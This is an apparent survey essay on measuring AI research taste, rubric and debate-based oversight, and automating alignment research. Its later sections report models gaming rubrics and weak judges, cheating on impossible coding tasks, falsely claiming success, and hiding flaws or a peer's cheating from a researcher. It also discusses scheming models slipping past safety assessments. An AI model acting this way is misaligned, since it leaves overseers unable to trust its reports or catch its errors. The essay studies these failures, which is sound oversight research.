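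In the strongest human attempts, the experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it was more exposed to the winner's curse. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

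More thinking between experiments may help. In one variant, Opus 5.0 was not allowed to sit idle during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It searched the literature more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for abandoning an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and it cost 53% more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement.

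### Faster progress to a similar score

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have not accelerated in the same way, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the final score rose only from 0.70 to 1.14.

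The two trends are compatible if each further gain takes more computing than the last. Suppose an expert's score is 0.8 after 10 hours of computing, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, so each doubling adds 0.1. A model that works twice as efficiently reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. One that works four times as efficiently reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and 1.2 after 40. The multiplier has doubled from 2 to 4, but the final score has risen by only about 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2.

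The right measure depends on the use. A laboratory that is short of processors and wants a known kind of improvement benefits from reaching it in half the time. For someone who wants results that people could not have reached, the final score is the better guide, and Opus 5.5 was only 14% ahead of the experts on that measure. "Taste doubles every three months" is a fair summary only if taste is measured by the time saved.

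### Taste where a score already exists

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick and clear feedback. Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, and the validation set comes from the same source as the test set. TasteVal therefore measures taste in settings like autoresearch, where somebody has already decided what to improve and how to measure it. A high multiplier is good evidence that a model can use a fixed budget well on such a problem, but it gives no direct evidence about whether the model would choose a problem worth working on.

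In one experiment, they took away some of this help by hiding the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks and telling the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the lower figures probably understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

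In almost all of these runs, the models built their own substitute test. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its prediction of the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good proxy is a part of research taste that the ordinary tasks do not require. Even in these runs, however, a true score existed, and the model had information about what kind of result would score well.

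The winning solutions were not very original either. Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they differed from published methods. Among submissions from the more efficient runs, most combined known components, some changed a component's structure, and none invented a component. The experts also invented none. People and models could both do well by choosing and adjusting known methods, so the tasks may not require invention.

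Testing a model takes up to

8 tasks × 6 runs × 40 hours = 1,920 GPU-hours.

At the paper's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the processors alone cost $4,800. If each attempt needed 10,000 GPU-hours, which is still small for a leading laboratory, the same design would take 480,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.2 million per model. Projects whose value takes years to appear would not fit into such a test, however large its budget.

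### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters care about research taste because a model with better taste gets more progress from the same processors. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development, has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, its research taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers.

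How fast the third stage goes depends on a race between two rates. As software improves, further improvements become harder to find, but better AI also has better taste. In a simplified form, with computing and coding ability held fixed,

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ S^(m − β),

where S is the current software efficiency, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of S. If m is smaller than β, progress slows down. If m is larger, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, because better taste would be enough to keep progress accelerating until it approached some physical or theoretical limit.

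The project acknowledges that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses. The rate at which taste improves was one of them until TasteVal, when Jaffe and Sherburn replaced it with their own estimate. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and found that the compute multiplier had doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings had implied a doubling about every 8 points. Those settings date from 16 August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly.

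With the new estimate, the share of simulations that reached a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that taste improves as fast in large parallel experiments as on one processor. They also assume that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the part it measures. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because quick scores make experimental taste easy to practise, and nobody has a comparable score for choosing problems. If problem choice improves more slowly, the 88% figure is too high.

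Forecasters have since moved in the same direction for a different reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with most of the acceleration due to AI. This kind of estimate covers all the effects of AI on a company's research, including better coding, so it doesn't measure taste separately.

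### Running the experiments an agent ranked last

TasteVal gives every Researcher the same problem, whereas agents in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had to think of their own experiments. The study used seven papers on language processing published in August and September 2026, so that few follow-ups existed for an agent to copy. Each of six models worked on each paper twice, once as a single agent and once as a team. Each time, it proposed five small experiments, stated in advance what result would count as a success, gave the probability of that result and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. One run produced nothing because the model's provider refused the request, which left 83 runs and 415 experiments.

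A separate coding agent then attempted all 415 ideas, including those ranked last, and 412 produced a result. Running all five ideas from each agent let Kanke check whether the agent's top-ranked idea was better than the ones it would normally have dropped. This was affordable because each experiment could use one graphics processor for at most 45 minutes. Proposing and running an experiment cost about $4 on average.

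Three language models judged the results and rated 194 of the experiments, slightly less than half, as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The four larger models being tested averaged about three sound, valuable and new experiments out of five, and the two smaller ones about one.

The agents were worse at telling which of their experiments would be best. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the agent wrote down first worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15), and nearly half the time it was the same experiment as the top choice. The agents' top choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

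Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first. Kanke had six models list follow-ups after reading only the original paper, and 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first appeared on one of these lists, against 35% of those they wrote fifth. For one paper, all eight runs of the larger models started with the same check of its argument. An agent that then ranks its ideas roughly in the order it wrote them will tend to favour the obvious ones. If it could run only one experiment, it would often choose one that other researchers were about to try anyway.

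The result an agent predicted also occurred more often for its first choices (47%) than for its last choices (29%). However, the agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the order. An agent with a limited budget might rank more carefully.

### What the forecasts measured

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

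where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the result occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192. Giving every experiment the average success rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents did know something about how their experiments would turn out.

But the agents' research gave them no measurable advantage in forecasting. They had searched the literature and could read the paper's code, yet a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals forecast almost as accurately. The difference was 0.006, well within the error. Part of the reason may be that each proposal had to be complete enough for a separate agent to carry out, so it already contained most of the useful information the proposer had.

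Accurate forecasts are not enough to show good taste. A perfectly calibrated agent that proposes experiments with a 95% chance of success would get an excellent average Brier score of about 0.05, while one that proposes experiments with a 50% chance would score 0.25. The second agent's experiments would usually be more informative, because their results are harder to predict. A search that rewarded low Brier scores would therefore push agents towards experiments that are hardly worth running.

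The agents also chose their own definitions of success, and some were much stricter than others. In four runs, agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the model reviewers agreed that all four results supported the idea. Three of the agents succeeded by their own definitions, which required a difference of 5 percentage points, but the fourth failed because it had required 8. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests than the Claude models and succeeded less often (25% of the time, compared with 52%), but they produced most of the experiments that went beyond the paper in an unexpected way. Half of the sound experiments that didn't produce the predicted result still gave clear evidence, usually against the hypothesis.

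After every experiment had been run, a judge still had to decide how much each result mattered. The three model judges agreed moderately on an experiment's value and poorly on whether it had followed the original plan. Two of them had also proposed and carried out experiments. The judges caught 8 of 10 faults that another model had planted in copies of finished experiments, and raised no false alarms on the originals. But they tended to rank obvious follow-ups highly, as the agents did, so some of the agreement between the agents and the judges may reflect a shared preference. No human researchers rated the experiments, so it is unknown whether they would have picked the same favourites.

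## Splitting a judgement into parts that can be checked

The judges in Kanke's study agreed only moderately on how valuable each experiment was, even though they had all the results. One response is to replace a hard judgement with easier ones. A rubric splits the judgement into written criteria, and debate narrows a disagreement to a point that a person can check. A third method is to train a model on questions with known answers, in the hope that it will also judge well on questions without known answers.

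### Rubrics drawn from papers

Writing criteria by hand, as the FrontierCode task writers did, is too slow for producing training data. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model write rubrics from published papers instead. For each paper, the model described the research goal as it stood before the researchers had their key idea. It then wrote 15 criteria that a good plan should meet and summarised the paper's solution. A second model cut the list to ten. The machine-learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper.

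The model in training, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, sees only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the same model grades the plan with the rubric and the reference solution in front of it, which makes grading easier than planning. For each criterion, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks, for example by being vague or overlooking a flaw. The plan meets the criterion only if that list is empty. The reward is

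(criteria met / total criteria) − penalty,

where the penalty applies to plans of more than 750 words. Without a limit the plans grew much longer, since a longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion. The model writes eight plans for each goal, and training makes it more likely to produce plans like those that scored above the group's average. If the average is 0.5, a plan that meets seven of the ten criteria counts as a good example, and one that meets four counts as a bad one.

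Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and judged that 84% of the criteria were necessary for a good plan. But the average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and the trained model's plans won 36% of comparisons on feasibility. Nobody carried out the plans, and the study by Si and colleagues showed that ratings can change considerably once the work is carried out.

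### A weak plan with full marks

For one of the test goals, the plan has to describe how to automatically improve the documentation that language models read before using a software tool. People wrote most of this documentation for other people, and it is often incomplete or wrong. The improvements have to be based on feedback from a model's own attempts to use the tools.

A weak plan for that goal would have a model call each tool with many dissimilar inputs, rewrite the documentation to match what happened, and repeat this without human involvement until two successive versions are nearly the same. The team would run the process with three different models and count the revision as a success if fewer calls return an error. The table grades the plan on five of the ten criteria, in shortened form.

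| Criterion | What the plan offers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | No person takes part | Yes |
| Updates the text repeatedly from the model's use of the tools | Rewrites it after each round of calls | Yes |
| Explores a wide range of uses | Chooses dissimilar inputs | Yes |
| Stops when successive versions barely change | Stops at that point | Yes |
| Works with different language models | Repeats the process with three | Yes |

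The plan scores 5 out of 5, but its measure of success is faulty, because a call can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. If a payment tool expects an amount in cents and the model enters euros, the call goes through, and the new documentation records the mistake as correct use. The plan includes no test of whether models complete more tasks with the new documentation than with the old. A better plan might include that test but have a person review a sample of the changes. It would fail the first criterion and score 4 out of 5, so the rubric would rank the worse plan higher.

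None of the other five criteria requires the missing test either. A strict grader could still reject the weak plan under the guideline about overlooked flaws, but it would have to notice the flaw without help from the rubric. The guidelines clearly matter in training. In a test with a smaller model, plans met 30% of the criteria after training with both the rubric and the guidelines, and about 20% after training with either one alone.

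In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found that almost all the specific criteria in existing datasets describe the method, while the design of the experiments is left to general guidelines. In their own dataset of 20,000 examples, 36% of the criteria concern experiments. In their tests on the dataset from Goel and colleagues, a model could infer 31% of the criteria for machine-learning papers and 34% for recent preprints from the question alone, so a plan could earn those marks by paraphrasing the question. Wang and colleagues reduced this share to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments.

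Their approach probably has the drawback that a good plan may lose marks for differing from what one group of researchers happened to do, much as overly strict software tests reject correct code. The risk grows as the criteria depend less on the question and more on that group's choices.

Training on these rubrics raised the average score of three small Qwen models on five benchmarks by about 5 points. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 33.7 to 38.6, while GPT-5.1 scored 54.5 without this training. The model that wrote PaperGym's criteria also graded all the answers, so the gains are stronger evidence that the trained models score higher on rubrics than that they write better research plans.

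### How training exploits a rubric

In the study by Goel and colleagues, the grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. They therefore used the version from step 100. They could detect the problem because a stronger grader existed, and they note that a laboratory training a frontier model would need human experts to do so.

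Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of such failures by training a model to answer medical and scientific questions. One cause is a grader that misapplies the rubric. At regular points in training, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of new marks that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

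The other cause is a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they worked without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.1 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a warning to see a doctor. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once and relied on model judges, but the two sets of preferences differ too much to be explained by a few noisy verdicts.

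*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some criteria at each training step, so that a model gains less from following a template, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised. This does not help when the full rubric lacks the criterion that matters. The weak documentation plan, for example, would get full marks on any selection from the five criteria in the table.

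### Reducing a large claim to a small one

A rubric fixes the smaller questions in advance, but an evaluator can also choose them while examining the work. Iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises, involves answering a hard question by combining the answers to easier ones, then training a model on the result. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right.

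Suppose one system claims that revised documentation helps models use tools. This claim depends on several smaller ones, for example that the test tasks were new, that both versions of the documentation were tested with the same number of attempts, and that the gain was larger than the noise. The opposing system challenges the one that looks weakest, say that the number of attempts was equal. The first system points to the logs, and the judge only has to check whether they show 500 attempts for each version.

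Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. If a claim rests on five smaller ones, each of those on five more, and so on for three levels, there are 5³ = 125 claims at the bottom. A debate follows a single path, so the judge checks only one of them. But this works only if the opponent finds the faulty claim and the whole argument fails when that claim is false.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps people judge questions outside their expertise. The questions came from ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which are proposed organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began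 with a mistaken belief about the general topic, so prior knowledge could not explain a good result.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting among several judges did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. An individual judge was still not very reliable after reading a debate, since random guessing would be right half the time.

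Results for model judges were mixed. Before they were given any prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of models did not significantly improve on their members' first answers. When all the members were alike, those in a minority with the right answer switched to a wrong one more often than those in a minority with a wrong answer switched to the right one.

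Every statement in the trial had a known answer, so the trial tested questions that were hard for the judges rather than questions on which experts disagree. Theorists have begun to study debates that rest on fallible or subjective judgements. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that its protocol is the best possible on each individual problem without further assumptions about the structure of the human judgements. Stronger guarantees would therefore require knowing more about how people judge.

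### Debate as a source of training rewards

A debate can also supply the reward for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model solved each problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the outcome.

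When Alice trained against the judge without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob in the loop, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. The peaks were 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. A gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because on a fuzzy task nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

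Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs his critiques grew longer and won almost every time, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title that Bob still used bold type and capital letters to insist that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They acknowledge that the word limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

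Wells and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, saw similar behaviour with other models. Their critic sometimes agreed with a solution, then condemned it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. The results come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word.

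It is also unclear how much of debate's benefit comes from the contest itself. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tested debate on programming, puzzles and formal proofs. Extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well as the solver had no measurable benefit. In a follow-up, Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, found that additional critiques helped mainly because the judge's scores were averaged over more of them. Searching for the single most damaging critique added little in most settings. If that holds more widely, debate works partly by reducing noise, and averaging would not remove a bias that the judge brings to every critique.

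All these training experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest moving to fuzzy tasks by training small models and using the judgements of a stronger model, which takes no part in training, as a proxy for the truth. The stronger model's biases would affect the results, but the test could at least show whether debate keeps a weak judge's decisions close to those of a better one.

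### The judgements that remain

Bowkis and colleagues make two objections to relying on decomposition for research. The first is that some of the smaller questions are fuzzy too. For example, a debate about whether a model is safe might depend on how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model reveals about the first. Experts can disagree about this, and getting it wrong can invalidate the conclusion. Decomposition still helps if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

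The second objection is that correct answers to the parts may not be enough to judge the whole. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is correct, but much research evidence consists of probabilities that depend on one another. Suppose a project will succeed if any one of three methods works, and a judge correctly gives each a 60% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the project's chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all rest on the same assumption, so that either all succeed or all fail, it is 60%. The judge's three estimates are right in both cases, but the judge also needs to know how the methods are related, which is another fuzzy question.

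Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on tasks that are hard for non-experts but easy for experts, using the experts' verdicts as the correct answers. Carro and colleagues' trial was similar, although it did not require combining answers. The proposed tests would include tasks with complicated correlations and measure how much each method helps the non-experts. A related test would ask AI agents to forecast sets of connected events, which would show directly whether they can combine dependent probabilities.

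Another proposal is to reduce how much evidence has to be combined. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and its accuracy would be the condensed set's score. People could then check the small set carefully. But if the original papers shared a mistaken assumption, the condensed set could reproduce it and still score well, because the score would reward faithful compression.

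### Training on questions with known answers

With generalisation, researchers avoid judging the hard task during training by training the model on a related task that they can score. They rely on the skill carrying over, much as weak-to-strong methods rely on a student becoming more accurate than its teacher's labels. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the hard task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task is predicting the results of existing honesty tests.

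Suppose two models both predict those results with 90% accuracy, but one has learned what makes models dishonest and the other has learned what the existing tests tend to flag. The difference appears only when they design a new experiment, and nobody has a reliable score for that. Confirming that gains on the training task transfer to the target task requires some measure of gains on the target task.

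The measure can be useful even if it is noisy. If its labels are right 87% of the time, as estimated earlier for researchers on TASTE, and the errors are random, a model that improved from 60% to 70% accuracy would appear to improve from about 57% to 65%. The apparent gain is smaller, but enough comparisons would reveal it. Biased labels are a more serious problem, because a model that had only learned the bias would appear to have learned the skill.

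There is some evidence of transfer where researchers can measure it. After training only on medical research goals, the model from Goel and colleagues scored 15% higher than before on machine-learning goals and 17.5% higher on the mixed preprints, where it beat the version trained on preprints. Both scores came from rubrics of the same kind, so the model may partly have learned a thoroughness that any such rubric rewards. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) instead uses points in completed agent runs where the agent could have gone in either of two directions, and labels the better direction by the run's later recorded outcome. Training on this kind of judgement also raised success on whole tasks. But transfer largely failed when Mule and colleagues tested their small forecasting model on papers from other fields.

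Some people expect broad training on checkable tasks to produce good judgement generally, and cite how well models now write as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can give reliable feedback on writing, even though it is a fuzzy task, so models probably learned it directly from that feedback. Where feedback is unreliable, they think relying on transfer could be justified by either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict it or a better way of judging the target task, which leads back to methods such as debate. In the meantime, they suggest training older models on various proxy tasks and testing them on research completed after their training data ends. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there are more finished projects they cannot have seen.

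In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. He did not know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had labels "don't actually benefit from reasoning". Debate and similar methods give a judge more reasoning to work with, so they would add little on a task where a first impression is as accurate as a long analysis.

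TASTE, published seven months later, offers a limited check of that guess. Claude Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, which is weak evidence that longer reasoning can help in judging research proposals. But this was one model reasoning alone, so the result does not show that debate would have helped.

Leike's fallback for fuzzy work is to write a rubric, let automated researchers optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit. Pfau doubts that anyone can isolate the fuzzy parts well enough for this. An agent that writes research code also decides what to plot, how to structure the program and which patterns deserve attention, and it is impractical to check every such choice. He also worries that transfer from checkable work is becoming less likely. Models can currently learn how a proof relates to a clear explanation of it because people have written both. As models'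 work moves beyond what people have done, there will be fewer such examples, and training will depend more on human preferences about work that people find hard to judge.

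## Whether unreliable judgement blocks automated alignment research

Pfau's doubts matter most in alignment research, because the field has no safe way to find out that a judgement was wrong. If a laboratory adopts a poor training recipe, its next model performs poorly and the laboratory tries something else. But the main question in alignment is whether a powerful model will behave well when it has a real chance to do serious harm, and nobody can safely test that directly. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as the model's behaviour in staged scenarios, its internal activity, or a weaker model with a similar flaw. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the model they care about.

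Bowkis and colleagues call the product of that judgement an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). If the estimate is too optimistic, a company may deploy the model before anyone discovers the mistake. The danger grows if each generation of agents does much of the safety research on the next, because a misaligned model that passed would then help to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that ordinary mistakes are enough to cause this failure.

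Good benchmark results don't remove this difficulty. Anthropic reports that the agents reduced ten alignment failures, but acknowledges that audits such as Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. It also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The title of another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure.

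### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people check whether a metric has improved. Much AI capabilities work is like this, as is some alignment work, such as lowering a model's rate of sycophancy.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzier, but they keep correcting their answers with new experiments and mathematical checks, and experts in fields like physics and biology have often reached agreement. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in this category.

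People can judge conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof is available by the time they need a verdict. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, and people have a poor record of settling disputes in both. In alignment, conceptual work includes working out how a model might become dangerous and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

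Conceptual and empirical research differ in how the work can be checked, not in how original it is. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions. A topic can also move between the two groups. Early proposals for AI debate were conceptual because models were too weak to try them, but labs now run experiments on debate.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the first two kinds. Companies that want AI to do biology or materials science face similar difficulties in evaluating its work, so they have a commercial reason to solve them. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on oversight and interpretability, which would help people evaluate conceptual work too. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy automated alignment researcher will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he accepts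 that the safety case for such a researcher would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, the same step that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Leike's case for workarounds

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people need only build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model can then work on aligning a superintelligence. Alignment researchers could read and understand what the model was doing, because it would be at about human level and working in their own field.

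Leike agrees that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but he doesn't think this has to hold it up, because researchers can already score progress in much of the field. They can use the performance gap recovered for weak-to-strong supervision, and automated audits similar to Petri for models in production. On these audits, which Leike calls a very imperfect measure, Anthropic's models improved a good deal between May and November 2025. Simple remedies often worked. After Anthropic added training material aimed at harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, the measured rate of that behaviour fell to about zero and stayed there.

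Leike reports that his field spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions based on taste. If agents turn out to be bad at those decisions, a laboratory could train them on examples of good ones. It could also let them try many things that a person with better taste would rule out, filter the findings, and have the agents replicate the most interesting ones many times. If all this fails, people could make the decisions themselves and still get much more done, because AI would do the engineering.

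AI could greatly speed up research even if humans kept every judgement of taste. If taste took 5% of a researcher's time and AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could finish projects 20 times as fast. But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of how much it matters. A researcher may choose a metric in an afternoon, and a flaw in it will affect every later experiment that uses it.

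Trying many ideas also has a drawback, because researchers then depend on a filter instead of taste to select the good ones. If the filter is weak, the best score tends to overstate that candidate's quality by more as the number of candidates grows (the winner's curse). Anthropic accepts a version of this, writing that if the volume of experiments can replace taste, the bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluation instead of ideas. Replication helps rule out lucky results, but it doesn't correct flaws in an experiment's design.

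### Taste or only diversity

Wen and colleagues go further than Leike and question whether taste is needed at all. If taste means only the ability to pick directions that turn out well, they write, "it’s debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". In their weak-to-strong experiments, training a model on its own predictions could work better than estimating the probability that each label is correct, even though the latter might sound elegant. Agents that try both methods don't need to know in advance which is better.

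Automated alignment research works if a reliable score can judge the results with little effort. Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because it is unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are not as neat. It suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as the scoping of a research project. This approach is still unproven, as the agents' method brought no clear gain in its one production trial.

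AI agents' research ideas may also lack diversity. Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with the papers researchers went on to write, and found that no group of agents matched the human community's diversity of ideas. When assigned directions, four of the six models cited a range of work up to three times as wide as the community's, but their ideas were still less varied. These agents only wrote proposals, and agents that can run experiments and learn from the results might produce more varied ideas.

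Wen and colleagues also support Leike's claim that people can follow the work of such agents, at least for now. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with those ideas themselves. However, they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand.

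### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people will miss more errors in AI research than in human research, even when the AI is trying to do the task. One reason is that developers train models partly on human approval. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes nine tenths of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 28 remain, and reviewers will miss 20 of them. The reports are much better, but the share of errors that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 71%. Training could also add errors that reviewers miss, if those errors make the work look more convincing.

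Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. AI systems can also produce more work than people have time to read carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people cannot follow. If agents begin to invent their own metrics, an unnoticed flaw in one metric will affect all the research that optimises for that metric.

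Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show a tendency to hide failure under pressure, but they don't measure how often such work gets past reviewers, because the developers knew the tasks were impossible and could recognise every false report.

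Pfau's objection that an agent makes fuzzy choices throughout its work also applies to Leike's estimate. A researcher who reports spending little time on taste may be counting only large decisions, such as which project to start. Small ones, such as which results to plot, take almost no time and seldom feel like decisions. People could keep the large decisions for themselves, but would have to redo most of the work to make the small ones too.

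### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has described how current agents behave when their work is hard to check. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he reports that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult tasks, they often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down or left out problems.

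In one case, Greenblatt had AI agents build a set of questions that each took several steps of reasoning. The first version gave away the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and did not mention the flaw. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the flaw immediately.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the first copy's account of its work often led the reviewer to overestimate how much had been done. Greenblatt also had several agents try to improve a score and asked another model to merge their approaches. One agent had cheated to get a much better score. The merging model knew this and said so when asked, but it had not clearly flagged the cheating earlier, and by then Greenblatt had wasted time refining the merged approach. He found that reviewers' ratings could correlate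 surprisingly weakly with real progress, partly because agents that cheated got less done but looked more successful. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on filtering many attempts, because the filter would tend to keep the attempts that involved cheating.

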